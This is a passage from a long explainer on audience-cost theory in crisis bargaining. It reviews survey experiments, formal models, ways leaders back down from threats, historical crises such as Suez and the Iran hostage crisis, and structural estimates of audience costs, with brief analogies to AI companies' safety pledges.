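The solution is *b* = 34, *k* = 17, *t* = 5 and *f* = 7. Keeping one's word is worth 17 points, making a threat loses 5, and sending troops gains 7. The 22-point penalty for backing out rather than staying out is 17 points for the broken word plus 5 for the threat. The 24-point gap between following through and backing out is 17 points for the broken word plus 7 for leaving the invader alone. In this sample, then, the broken word accounts for most of the punishment by either measure.

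Each of these estimates could be off by about 5 points either way. The equations also assume that breaking a promise offends people as much as breaking a threat. If it offends them less, as Levy and colleagues suspected, the 5 points attributed to the threat is an overestimate.

A later result casts more doubt on the 17 points. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint posted before peer review, reports a repeat of Levy and colleagues' experiment in July and August 2021. Participants again punished a president who backed out of a threat, but they supported one who backed into a war as much as one who was consistent. In the equations, a penalty of zero for backing in means that *k* equals *t*, so the broken word would account for only half of the penalty for backing out. The preprint concludes that researchers may have overstated the importance of inconsistency, or that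 it matters only in some periods and contexts.

Safety pledges resemble the backing-in case more than the threat that Tomz studied, because a lab that breaks one goes ahead after promising to hold back. If the 2021 result is right, audiences may mind that sort of reversal much less than the usual experiments imply.

Averages can also hide disagreement within an audience. Kertzer and Brutger stressed that the punishment depends on who the leader's constituents are. Suppose half the audience are hawks, who generally favor force, and half are doves, who generally oppose it. The approval rates below are invented, but their averages match Levy and colleagues' results.

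| | Stay out | Follow through | Back out | Belligerence cost | Inconsistency cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doves | 66% | 34% | 30% | 32 | 4 |
| Hawks | 36% | 72% | 28% | −36 | 44 |

A president who depends on these doves would lose 36 points by making a threat and retreating, compared with 8 if he depended on the hawks. Yet the doves do almost nothing to make his threat believable, because once he has made it, they dislike him nearly as much for fighting as for retreating. A president who depends on the hawks would lose 44 points by retreating instead of fighting, so a rival should take his threat seriously.

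### Why a sensible audience would punish

The experiments show that people disapprove of empty threats, but not that they have good reason to. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz, whom Ashworth and Ramsay quote, objected that anyone who has played poker knows bluffing can be a sensible strategy. He asked why voters would punish a leader merely for getting caught bluffing.

Audiences may punish a leader's reversal because they care about the country's reputation abroad. Fearon wrote of the "international loss of credibility, face, or honor," and Alexandra Guisinger and Alastair Smith later argued that citizens punish dishonest leaders because a country needs a reputation for honesty when it negotiates. Levy and colleagues found some support for this. Much of the punishment for both kinds of reversal was associated with a belief that other countries would be less likely to trust American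 threats and promises in future. Judgments of the president's competence and of the country's general reputation mattered less consistently. But people gave these answers after reading about the president's conduct, and someone who disliked what he did might rate him badly on every question that followed. The Duck of Minerva post argues that audiences mostly do not care about reputation.

If voters punish leaders for backing down because it hurts the country's reputation, a leader with good grounds for reversing will escape punishment only if foreigners can see those grounds. Suppose he retreats because of secret intelligence that the war would be a disaster. Voters may trust him entirely, but other governments see only an abandoned threat, so voters who care about reputation should still hold the retreat against him.

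A second answer is that a retreat suggests the leader is a poor one. In a 1998 article, Alastair Smith modeled voters who cannot observe a leader's ability and so judge it by how he handles a crisis. Suppose that half of all leaders are able, and that able leaders abandon one threat in ten while the others abandon three in ten. Of 100 leaders who make a threat, 5 able ones and 15 others will retreat. A leader who retreats therefore has a 25% chance of being able, while a new leader has a 50% chance, so a voter should choose the replacement. She does this to get a better leader, not to punish the old one. Ashworth and Ramsay (2019), in *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, an earlier draft of their paper, point out that from the outside this kind of selection can look just like an audience cost.

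Here the reason for retreating matters a great deal. If something nobody could have foreseen forces able and less able leaders to retreat equally often, voters learn nothing about a leader's ability from his retreat, and the chance that he is able stays at 50%. But if he could have learned the same facts before he made the threat, voters should still think less of his ability. This fits Levy and colleagues' finding that people did not penalize a president who backed out of a threat after citing new information and saying that military experts agreed.

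A third possibility is that people punish a leader only when they care about what he has abandoned. In *Satisfaction, Alternatives, Investments*, Hoffman and Agnew borrow a theory from social psychology about why people stay committed to relationships. Using the United Nations and NATO as cases, they argue that citizens will penalize a broken foreign policy promise only if they are already committed to the asset or relationship at stake. On this view, good reasons for backing down will help a leader only with voters whose commitment those reasons weaken.

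In Ashworth and Ramsay's own model, voters adopt a rule for keeping or dismissing leaders because of how the rule will influence leaders' behavior in a crisis. This explanation does not require voters to care about consistency, worry about reputation or learn anything about a leader's ability.

Suppose Home holds 40 of a resource worth 100 and Foreign holds the rest. A war would cost each country 10 and give the winner the whole resource. Home's leader privately learns his country's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. He can accept the present division or demand more. If he demands more, Foreign offers a new division, and he either accepts it or goes to war. He values staying in office as much as the whole resource, so a 20-point drop in his chance of keeping his job is as bad for him as losing 20 of the resource.

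In the 2019 draft, Foreign's best offer equals the weakest winning chance at which a leader would make a demand, plus Foreign's cost of war. If leaders make a demand only when their chance of winning is at least 50%, Foreign offers 60. But without any punishment, that offer would tempt every leader to make a demand, even one with no hope of winning. Foreign would expect this and offer less, so the equilibrium offer is 40, which is what Home already has.

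Now suppose voters lower a leader's chance of staying in office by 20 points if he starts a crisis, whether he then settles or fights. A leader with poor prospects gains 20 from an offer of 60 but loses 20 in job security, so he is no longer tempted to start one. Foreign can then treat a demand as a sign of strength and make the better offer.

| | No punishment | 20 points less likely to stay in office |
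|---|---|---|
| Leader makes a demand | 70% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Foreign's offer | 40 | 60 |
| War | 50% of the time | 30% of the time |
| Home citizens' average result, after war costs | 52.5 | 54.5 |

This punishment is entirely a belligerence cost. Leaders who fight bear it as heavily as leaders who settle, but it still makes demands more believable because it discourages weak leaders from making them. So Tomz's respondents could have been behaving sensibly even if they did not value consistency at all.

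Ashworth and Ramsay found that the best rule for voters always makes a leader who settles a crisis less likely to stay in office than one who never started it. They assume that leaders suffer less from war than citizens do, which makes leaders too ready to fight. If the total cost of war is low, voters should correct for this by favoring leaders who settle over leaders who fight. If it is high, they should favor leaders who fight, because this strengthens the leader's bargaining position, and no war then happens.

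Under this rule, good reasons do not excuse a leader. In the example, a leader who settles for 60 has gained 20 for his country without a war, but voters must still make him less likely to keep his job. If they forgave him because the outcome was good, the next leader with a weak army would make the same demand, and Foreign would stop offering 60. Voters could safely excuse a leader only for reasons that they could check and that he could not have known when he made the demand.

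Probably few voters reason this way, and the model does not require them to. Ashworth and Ramsay treat the voters' rule as fixed in advance and work out which rule would serve voters best. All leaders in the model are equally able, so voters lose nothing by dismissing one who has just done well. Real voters would be tempted to keep a leader who had proved himself.

### What an imaginary crisis cannot show

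The experiments measure how people react to a retreat they are sure to have noticed. Trager and Vavreck put a bulleted summary of the president's words and actions at the top of each page of questions so that participants wouldn't forget them. Outside a survey, many people never hear the original threat, and those who do may hear the president deny backing down. Trager and Vavreck expected presidents to control their audience costs less precisely in real life, because the reaction depends partly on how opponents and the press present the story.

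The researchers also asked for opinions within minutes, and none of these studies measured whether people still minded a month later or whether their disapproval changed their vote. Participants said whether they approved of how the president had handled one crisis, and a voter can disapprove of that and still prefer him to his opponent. An audience cost of 16 points in a survey could therefore lead to a much smaller loss at an election, or none.

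Levy and colleagues asked participants what they thought of the president's first statement before telling them what he did next. This question may have made the reversal more striking, but the results were much the same when they repeated the survey without it on a smaller sample.

Most importantly, these stories don't name the president and usually omit his reasons. That makes it easier to isolate the effect of a broken threat, but real leaders who back down almost always explain why, and they word their threats with a possible retreat in mind.

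## How leaders reverse at little cost

A way of backing down that spares a leader the audience cost helps him, but a rival who can see it has less reason to take his threat seriously. How much credibility the leader loses depends on which way he uses.

### Giving a reason

The most obvious excuse for backing down is that the facts have changed. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested this excuse in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). Some participants in their experiment read that a president had threatened force but backed down because new information suggested that a war was not in American interests, and that military experts agreed. Levy and colleagues report that 39% approved of this president, compared with 33% for one who never got involved. The difference was not statistically significant, so the excuse seems to have removed the audience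 cost without making retreat more popular than staying out.

Levy and colleagues reused the wording in their own experiment and also applied it to a scenario in which a president promised to stay out of a conflict and then went to war. The table shows their results beside the approval rates already given.

| | Kept his word | Reversed, no reason given | Reversed, citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
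| Sent no troops | 51% | 29% | 65% |
| Sent troops | 53% | 41% | 51% |

The excuse gained 36 points for the president who backed out of a threat and 10 points for the one who reversed himself by going to war. It may have helped the second president less because people who heard no reason were already 8 points more likely to come up with the same excuse for him than they were for the first.

The president who retreated with an excuse also did 14 points better than the one who had stayed out from the start. This was probably because people who read about the retreat learned that experts opposed the war, not because they were rewarding an empty threat. People who read about the president who stayed out heard nothing about whether he was right to. The story of the retreat also stated the new information as a fact, whereas a real president would have to ask the public to take his word for it.

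Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested an excuse with much less substance, that backing down was "in America's interest." They ran their experiment during the presidential transition of 2016 and varied whether the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President." Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, but both Trump and Obama could reduce the audience cost by giving this excuse. Even Democrats accepted it from Trump, although they doubted his credibility.

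This result is awkward for the theory, because any leader can appeal to the national interest at any time, without new facts or anyone's agreement. Trager and Vavreck pointed out that a threat is much less credible if war would hurt a leader more politically than backing down. In their second experiment, a president who fought and lost was still 16 points more popular than one who backed down without explaining himself. If an excuse won back even half of the 36 points that Levy and colleagues measured, backing down would be more popular than fighting and losing. The two experiments used different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good excuse can cancel the political advantage of fighting.

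### Leaving the threat vague

A threat can be vague about when the speaker will act, what would make him act and what he would do. In August 2012, President Obama said that it would "change my calculus" if the Syrian government moved or used "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons. He gave no deadline, did not say how many weapons would be too many, and promised only to think again. Taken literally, his statement let him do nothing without breaking his word. But many people took it as a promise to use force, so vague wording does not guarantee an easy way to back down.

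Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, who studied crises since 1945, found that leaders rarely make unambiguous threats. Trager and Vavreck's experiment suggests one reason, since participants punished a president less for abandoning a vague threat than a specific one. Levy and colleagues suspected that a clear trigger matters too. The president in their experiment threatened to send troops "if the attack continued," so participants could easily tell when he had failed to act. His promise to stay out had no such condition, which may be why they punished him less for breaking it. Levy and colleagues left that explanation for another study to test.

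A threat changes what a government does only over a range of war costs as wide as the audience cost. If approval points stand in for audience cost, Trager and Vavreck's specific threat would change the decision over a range of 24 points and their vague one over a range of 15, almost 40% narrower. The real loss of credibility may be greater, because nobody in the experiment could doubt that the invasion had happened, whereas a leader whose trigger is unclear can also argue that the moment to act never came.

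Besides making retreat easier, a vague threat can discourage small provocations while doing less than a specific threat to stop a large one. A leader who threatens war over an invasion has told his opponent that a blockade might be safe. If he says only that he "will not tolerate" aggression, the opponent has to guess which acts he means and may avoid more of them.

### Keeping it secret

People can't punish a retreat they never hear about. A leader can threaten in private, so that nobody at home knows if he backs down, or he can stand firm in public and concede in private. Kennedy conceded in private during the Cuban missile crisis. His brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its nuclear missiles from Turkey, provided the Soviets kept the bargain secret. Most Americans learned of it many years later.

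In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) showed that private threats can work as well as public ones, even though they should be less believable because they create no audience cost. In his model, the government that receives the threat also has a domestic audience, and giving in to a public threat humiliates its leader. A private threat spares the leader this humiliation, so he needs less persuading to give in.

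The target in the earlier example, which stood to lose 100 by conceding and 160 in a war, would give in to a private threat if it thought the chance of war was at least 62.5%. If the threat were public, its leader would also lose 30 at home by giving in, for a total of 130, so he would hold out unless he thought the chance of war was at least 81%. He would therefore yield to a private threat he thought 65% likely to be genuine but resist a public one he thought 80% likely to be genuine.

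Kurizaki's historical example is the dispute over the border between Alaska and Canada. President Theodore Roosevelt agreed in 1903 to put the question to a tribunal, but privately warned the British government, which conducted Canada's foreign relations, that he would draw the border himself if the tribunal failed to settle it. British ministers could consider the warning without having to answer it in front of an indignant public.

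A private threat needs something other than voters to make it believable. Robert Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over an important security question can damage two states' whole relationship, including their cooperation on other matters. A government that does not care enough to fight has less reason to run that risk, so the other side learns something even from a private threat. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager also cites Anne Sartori's argument that governments need a reputation for honest bargaining, which they would lose by bluffing. But he notes that threats with no direct cost sometimes have no effect between bitter adversaries. Hostile governments have little goodwill left to lose, so private threats should work better between states that still want something from each other.

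Outside observers seem to give private threats some weight. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports an experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis, with the country's circumstances varied at random. Both kinds of threat made people think the country more likely to stand firm. Public threats did more, but the effect was small. A foreign ministry that knows the other government well might judge differently from these ordinary citizens.

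*Tying Hands behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) offers an explanation for why enemies sometimes trust private reassurances, even when a leader gives up nothing by making them. If the leader's own public would hate the terms, the enemy can hurt him by publishing them, which gives it a reason to believe he is serious. Kennedy's secret promise in 1962 to remove missiles from Turkey fits this account, since the Soviets could have embarrassed him by revealing it. His brother Robert seems to have understood this, because he handed back a Soviet letter that put the bargain in writing.

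A secret concession does not weaken the public threat at the time, because the audience still thinks the leader stood firm. But once other governments learn that a public refusal came with a private deal, they have reason to hold out for private deals of their own.

Secrecy can also fail if the audience must eventually approve the result. An event report from Tufts University on diplomacy over the war in Ukraine warns that people may feel blindsided by the terms if talks stay secret too long, which can prevent ratification. Secret talks also invite leaks, true and false. The leader may then be punished both for the concession and for hiding it.

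### Letting a court decide

If giving up territory in a negotiation would be too politically damaging, a leader can let a court or an arbitrator award it to the other country. He can then tell voters that the judges ordered the concession and that the country honors its legal obligations.

Allee and Huth (2006), in *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement*, looked for this "political cover" in nearly 1,500 rounds of talks over disputed territory. They argued that leaders who expect a heavy audience cost for conceding voluntarily should prefer a legal ruling to a negotiated deal. They found that leaders were more likely to choose courts or arbitration when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition, and when the dispute mattered greatly to people at home. These findings do not show how much a ruling reduces the punishment, or whether voters believe the excuse.

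A leader might even accept worse terms to get political cover. Suppose he would lose territory worth 40 in a negotiated settlement and suffer another 20 in political damage at home for conceding it. A court would probably take territory worth 50, but voters would blame him less, so the political damage would be only 5. His total loss would be 55 in court and 60 through negotiation, so he goes to court even though he expects to lose more land.

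A leader cannot make up a court ruling as he can an appeal to the national interest, but he does choose whether to go to court, and he may have a good idea of how the judges will rule. *Bargaining Power and the Arbitration and Adjudication of Territorial Claims* models arbitration as part of bargaining under the threat of war and concludes that states pursue and obey such rulings only when they expect the outcome to reflect the balance of power between them. If that is right, a weaker state's leader who agrees to arbitration has largely decided to concede already, and the ruling mostly makes the concession easier to explain.

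The Alaska tribunal shows how this can work. It had three American members, two Canadians and one Englishman, Lord Alverstone, the Lord Chief Justice. Alverstone sided with the Americans on most of the border, and Canadians directed much of their anger at him. Roosevelt had privately made clear what he would do if the ruling went the other way.

Delegation weakens a threat even before the court rules. If a rival expects the leader to eventually accept arbitration, it can refuse every demand and wait for him to propose it. The threat of war then protects only the share of the territory that a court would probably award him.

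### Getting one's own side to agree

Most voters can't judge whether a retreat was wise, so they look at who supports it. The excuse Levy and colleagues tested combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts, so they separated the two in a follow-up survey. Each reduced the penalty for inconsistency on its own, though new intelligence did slightly more. Expert agreement therefore helps a leader even without new facts.

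A party that likes its leader won't necessarily excuse him for backing down. Evers and colleagues found that Republicans punished Trump for it as much as Democrats did. A leader may therefore need people his supporters trust to defend the retreat openly.

The value of an endorsement depends on whether the endorser might have refused. Suppose half of all retreats are justified. The leader's closest allies defend every retreat, so their support leaves a voter's estimate that this one is justified at 50%. The hawks in his party defend 80% of justified retreats and 20% of unjustified ones, so their support should raise her estimate to 80%, and their refusal should lower it to 20%.

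This is why endorsement by hawks does less harm to the original threat. A rival knows that a leader thinking of bluffing can count on his allies to defend him if he backs down. The leader can't count on the hawks, so he still has to fear the audience cost. Generals and official experts fall somewhere in between. They know more than voters do, but the leader may have appointed them or may choose which ones to quote.

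### Which excuses keep a threat believable

Anything that makes it easier for leaders to back down when they should will also tempt them to back down when they shouldn't. An excuse can avoid this problem if the leader cannot make it up.

Suppose a government threatens war over an island worth 100, and its leader will lose 50 at home if he backs down. A war would win the island at a cost of 130, or 200 if an ally closes the ports the fleet relies on. The ally closes them one time in five, for its own reasons, and everybody can see when it does.

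If voters accept no excuses, the leader loses 50 by backing down. He loses 30 by fighting when the ports are open and 100 when they are closed, so he fights only when they are open. His rival should therefore expect a war four times out of five.

Now suppose voters will forgive him if he says that a secret military assessment has shown the war to be too costly. Nobody else can read the assessment, so he can say this whether or not it is true. He then loses nothing by backing down and still loses 30 by fighting, so he always backs down, and the rival can ignore the threat. Even if voters only half believe him and punish him by 25 instead of 50, he loses less by backing down than by fighting.

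If voters forgive him only when the ports are closed, he fights just as often as he did when they accepted no excuses.

| What voters excuse | Ports open (4 in 5) | Ports closed (1 in 5) | Chance of fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fights | Retreats, loses 50 | 80% |
| A secret assessment | Retreats, loses nothing | Retreats, loses nothing | 0% |
| Closed ports only | Fights | Retreats, loses nothing | 80% |

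The closed ports do not make the threat less credible, because they excuse only a retreat that the leader would have made anyway. Other checkable facts could make it less credible if voters accepted them as excuses. For example, if voters also forgave him for retreating in bad weather, he would back down whenever it rained, and the rival would wait for rain.

The fact must also be outside both sides' control. Otherwise, the leader could quietly ask his ally to close the ports, or the rival could bribe the ally to do it, as Schelling's house seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. The same concerns apply to the exceptions that AI companies write into their safety pledges, such as a release if competitors press ahead.

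Audiences could keep a threat credible by being more skeptical of leaders' reasons for backing down. In the example, every leader who wants to back down will cite a secret assessment, but the ports are closed only one time in five, so voters who understood this would give the claim a 20% chance of being true. The participants in these experiments were more trusting, but the stories gave them little reason to doubt the president. In a real crisis, opponents and journalists would quickly give voters reasons for doubt.

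Leaders may not want to make the most credible threat they can. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025) argues that governments generally prefer flexible policies to tying their hands, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. On his view, a leader who leaves himself room to back down sensibly accepts a weaker threat in return for a better chance of avoiding a war he does not want.

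## Whether audience costs appear in real crises

Historians can name very few leaders who lost support for making empty threats. Either voters usually punish such threats only lightly, or leaders fear the punishment so much that they seldom risk it.

### Why punished leaders are hard to find

In *Looking for Audience Costs*, Schultz (2001) used a formal model and simulated data and found that, because of the selection problem, direct tests understate both the average audience cost and the difference in audience costs between democracies and other governments.

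As a hypothetical example, suppose a bluff works half the time. A leader gains 30 if the bluff works and bears his audience cost if it fails, so only leaders with audience costs below 30 will bluff. Suppose also that there are 1,000 democracies, with audience costs spread evenly from 20 to 100, and 1,000 dictatorships, with audience costs spread evenly from 0 to 80.

| | Democracies | Dictatorships |
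|---|---|---|
| Average audience cost, all leaders | 60 | 40 |
| Leaders who bluff | 125 | 375 |
| Average audience cost, leaders who bluff | 25 | 15 |

A researcher who measured every punishment perfectly would still underestimate audience costs, putting the average in democracies at 25 instead of 60 and the gap between democracies and dictatorships at 10 instead of 20. She would also find three times as many punished dictators as punished democrats. A count of AI companies that broke their pledges would have the same bias, because a company that expects to be punished for breaking a pledge may never make it.

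Selection starts before anyone makes a threat. Baum (2004) argued in *Going Private* that American presidents prefer to handle a crisis privately when the strategic stakes are modest. The public crises that historians study are therefore disproportionately serious ones, in which a president has strong reasons to stand firm besides audience costs.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, accepted that selection matters but thought that defenders of the theory relied on it too heavily. Audience costs work only if leaders run some risk of punishment, and leaders sometimes fail to carry out their threats, so the consequences should occasionally be visible. The formal models support this argument. In the earlier game, 171 of the 640 threats ended in retreat when the audience cost was 40.

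### Whether democracies win more of their disputes

Researchers can't measure audience costs directly, so many have tested Fearon's suggestion that democracies should back down less often than dictatorships. Partell and Palmer (1999), in *Audience costs and interstate crises*, compared the outcomes of military disputes with countries' political systems and strength, and reported strong support for Fearon's model. Contrary to the model, they also found that the balance of military power affected who won.

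Other early studies also found that democracies had an advantage. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, list findings that pairs of democracies escalate less during a crisis and that democracies meet less resistance when they start disputes.

Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, then found that the standard datasets contained few successful threats by democracies, and few threats of any kind. Datasets of military disputes can include border clashes or seizures of fishing boats in which neither government demands anything, and such incidents provide no evidence about whether governments believe threats. Using a new collection of explicit demands backed by threats of force, covering 1918 to 2001, they found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other countries' did.

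This undermines the evidence for a democratic advantage, but it does less to weaken audience cost theory, which does not depend on democracy. Dictators may also face audiences who can punish them, such as generals or party officials. If so, democracies and dictatorships could do equally well because leaders in both face audience costs.

Selection could also hide a real democratic advantage. If other governments know that a democracy will find it hard to back down, they may settle easy disputes with it before it makes a threat. Its threats would then come in the harder disputes, and its success rate would look ordinary.

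Even if democracies clearly did better in crises, that would not prove that audience costs were the reason. Gartzke and Lupu point out that whatever made a country democratic may also have made it good at crises. They compare the problem to a drug trial, which can show that a drug relieves symptoms without showing how. Snyder and Borghard describe another explanation, from Schultz, for why democracies' threats might be believed. It does not depend on voters caring about consistency. An opposition party usually has something to gain by attacking a rash threat, so if it supports the government, a rival state can infer that the country is united behind the policy.

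### Individual crises

Some researchers used diplomatic records, speeches and polls to study how a leader's fear of punishment affected a crisis. Snyder and Borghard looked through crises after 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and selected the ones that seemed most favorable to the theory. They found no clear case in which the public opposed military action before the threat and then punished its leader for not carrying it out, which would have been the best evidence for the theory.

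They gave four reasons why audience costs rarely matter. Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves without a way out. Publics care more about the policy than about whether the leader kept his word. Publics also care about national honor, but would feel humiliated by a retreat whether or not anyone had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents don't understand the domestic pressure on a democratic leader the way the theory requires.

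Older research supports the claim about leaders. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied threats in twentieth-century crises and found no case of a government using a threat to create a commitment it did not already have. Governments that issued clear ultimatums had almost always already decided to fight.

The Suez crisis is the closest thing to an exception. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalized the Suez Canal in July 1956. At the end of October, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull their forces back ten miles from the canal, and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. The two governments bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, but stopped within days after the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars.

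British opinion did not turn against the prime minister, Anthony Eden, for failing to carry through what he had threatened. In September, 49% of the public opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34% supported it. After the ceasefire, 53% approved of Eden's handling of the situation. In December, 53% thought he had been right to accept the ceasefire, and 34% wanted the operation to have continued. Eden resigned in January 1957 because of ill health, though some hawkish members of his party may have gently pushed him. The Conservatives increased their majority at the next election.

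In France, the share of people satisfied with Prime Minister Guy Mollet rose from 29% before the crisis to 39% the following March. Mollet was in an unusually comfortable position because most of the public had not wanted to use force, and those who had could blame the British for stopping.

Suez is strong evidence that a public that dislikes a threat will forgive a leader for abandoning it, but weaker evidence against audience cost theory as a whole. If Eden's audience cost was low, the theory implies that Nasser had good reason to ignore the ultimatum. Snyder and Borghard looked for a leader who made a clear threat and then retreated, so they were also likely to find one who had little to fear from retreating. But anyone who defends the theory this way must accept that a democratic leader can make an explicit public threat and still fail to commit himself to carrying it out.

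Public opinion affected President Obama's choices over Syria in a similar way. In August 2013, a year after he had warned the Syrian government about chemical weapons, a sarin attack killed hundreds near Damascus. Obama said he had decided to strike but would first ask Congress. Polls found that more Americans opposed air strikes than supported them, and Congress never held a full vote. In September the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons, and Obama did not strike.

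Many politicians and foreign policy experts accused Obama of damaging American credibility, as the theory predicts. But he had little reason to expect most voters to punish him for not starting a war they opposed. Whether he backed down is also debatable, since Syria made a large concession while the threat was still in force.

The Iran hostage crisis seems at first to fit the theory better, because American voters did punish President Carter. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. On 17 April 1980, after economic pressure had failed, Carter said that "some sort of military action" was the only next step he could see if new sanctions did not work. A week later he launched a rescue mission. It failed, and he took no other military action. By June, 74% of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively, and in November he lost the election.

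Snyder and Borghard argued that the public had wanted tougher action before Carter threatened it. In January, three months before the threat, 58% thought he should have done more to end the crisis. After the rescue attempt, 65% said he should have tried it sooner. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that Carter's actions had fallen short of his threats.

That last finding is weaker evidence than it seems because, as they acknowledged, pollsters never asked about the broken threat. A voter angry that Carter had talked tough and done too little would have told a pollster that he was not tough enough, and so would a voter who had wanted force from the start. The polls show that anger over the policy was widespread, but not how much the broken threat added to it.

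Snyder and Borghard thought that the 1962 war between China and India came closest to fitting the theory. In 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's correspondence with China about their disputed border, which angered the public. He reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave up the territory. India later moved troops forward, and China attacked in October 1962.

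Snyder and Borghard pointed out that Nehru, who seemed to have trapped himself, had wanted an unyielding policy all along. He chose to move troops forward at the end of 1960, after public interest in the border had died down. They also doubted that Nehru, who dominated Indian politics, was as vulnerable as he claimed. The Indian public opposed concessions because it saw China as an aggressor and expected India to win.

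Backing down did leaders little political damage in Suez and Syria because much of the public opposed force. In Iran and India, the public wanted a hard line, so retreat was politically damaging whether or not the leader had made a threat. Leaders' words mattered less than the theory implies.

### Whether documents can settle the question

The historian Marc Trachtenberg studied great-power crises from the 1870s onward. According to Slantchev, he argued that democratic leaders avoid tying their own hands, that opponents take no notice when leaders do tie them, and that other factors better explain how the crises ended.

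Slantchev agreed that other factors matter more in many crises but thought Trachtenberg's first two claims were hard to reconcile. If public commitments bind leaders, their opponents should notice, and if the commitments aren't binding, leaders have no reason to avoid them. Slantchev found the evidence for the first claim, that leaders avoid such commitments, stronger and took it as support for the theory, since leaders would be unlikely to work so hard to avoid commitments that were harmless.

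This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Leaders may avoid public threats because such threats might provoke the opponent or alarm allies, and Slantchev acknowledged both motives. An opponent may also fail to notice a real commitment.

Slantchev also found support for the theory in Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911, during a dispute with France over Morocco, the German foreign secretary Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter made threats that aroused nationalist feeling in Germany. Trachtenberg wrote that the government "ended up paying a huge political price" when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliating defeat. Germany was not a democracy, so this case suggests that elected leaders are not the only ones who face audience costs.

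The Fashoda crisis of 1898, when British and French forces confronted each other on the upper Nile, is harder to classify. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, published his uncompromising correspondence with France, after which he could not make even minor concessions. Slantchev counted this as a case of a government bound by going public. Snyder and Borghard had already argued in a 2011 article that the British public was furious with France before publication and that hardliners in his cabinet were already pressing him. On their reading, publication revealed how little freedom Salisbury had and did not reduce it much further.

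Gartzke and Lupu doubted that historians could settle such arguments from documents. A leader trying to bind himself through public opinion would have good reason not to write this down, since a public that learned of the plan might not react as he intended. Many politicians also act on instinct and never state their motives. The lack of any mention of audience costs in the archives is therefore weak evidence that a leader did not care about them.

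Gartzke and Lupu also objected to how the critics chose their cases. Studying the crises in which audience costs are most likely to matter can show that they matter less than people thought, but not that leaders are unable to use them to make a threat believable. This is fair, but Snyder and Borghard were mainly disputing Fearon's claim that domestic audiences are crucial to how crises unfold. If that were true, at least some of the most favorable cases should have offered clear evidence of it.

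Snyder and Borghard's sample is also limited because the United States took part in 54 of the crises, more than twice as many as any other democracy. A country that strong often gets its way because of its army and may have little need to tie its hands with public threats. They discussed this problem and noted that the Soviet Union was a formidable opponent in several of the crises.

### Estimating audience costs from the pattern of disputes

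Some researchers have tried to estimate unobserved audience costs through structural estimation. They write down a game, assume that governments play it sensibly, and search for the payoffs that make the governments' actual behavior most likely.

Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, modeled the behavior of 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. Each month, a pair is at peace, in a crisis or at war. Each country chooses a peaceful, threatening or warlike action without knowing the other's choice, and the more hostile choice determines the next month's state. For example, if one country threatens and the other does nothing, the next month begins in crisis.

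Each country prefers some states of the relationship to others, depending on the pair's trade, relative military power and level of democracy. Hostile actions lower a country's payoff by an amount that varies with its wealth and the size of its army. The payoff from a hostile action may also change if the other side is hostile too. A country bears an audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent maintains or raises the level of hostility. This cost is fixed for each country, and the researchers do not know it beforehand.

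The researchers estimate a country's audience cost partly from how often it starts disputes and how often it gives way in them. Of two countries with the same wealth, armies and trade, facing similar opponents, the one that gives way much less often probably has the larger audience cost. Counting retreats isn't enough, though, because a country's opponents also adjust to its audience cost. The method therefore requires every country's behavior to make sense given what it expects its opponent to do, now and in later months.

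The estimates suggested that leaders in every country lose something by backing down, although the model allowed for negative audience costs, which would mean that a leader benefits from retreating. Democracies had larger audience costs than autocracies on average, but there were many exceptions. For example, Belarus and Turkmenistan had substantial audience costs, and South Korea's were about the same as North Korea's. Countries with more rivals tended to have smaller audience costs, possibly because voters under constant threat let their leaders do what they must to avoid war. Countries with a free press tended to have larger ones, as Slantchev's 2006 model had implied, but the correlation was weak.

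Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco then calculated what would happen if one country's audience cost became slightly larger. They counted each pair twice, once from each country's side.

| If country A's audience cost rises | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A starts disputes more often | 81% |
| A backs down less often | 78% |
| B backs down more often | 75% |
| B starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The pair spends more time at peace | 65% |

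Country A becomes more aggressive because it can expect B to give way, while B becomes more cautious for the same reason. B's caution usually outweighs A's aggression. When both countries' audience costs rise together, 80% of pairs spend more time at peace. In the earlier game of a single challenge, where only one side could start a dispute, larger audience costs could lead to more wars. That game left out the disputes a country with large audience costs avoids because others decide not to challenge it.

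These percentages describe how the fitted model behaves, and nobody has observed a country's audience cost rising while everything else stayed the same. "Audience cost" also has a broader meaning here than elsewhere. It applies to any country that de-escalates first, including one that never made a threat. It also probably includes some of the loss of the island or border that a country gives up when it yields, because the model has no separate term for that loss. A country that cares intensely about its territory, and so rarely yields, could therefore seem to have a demanding public.

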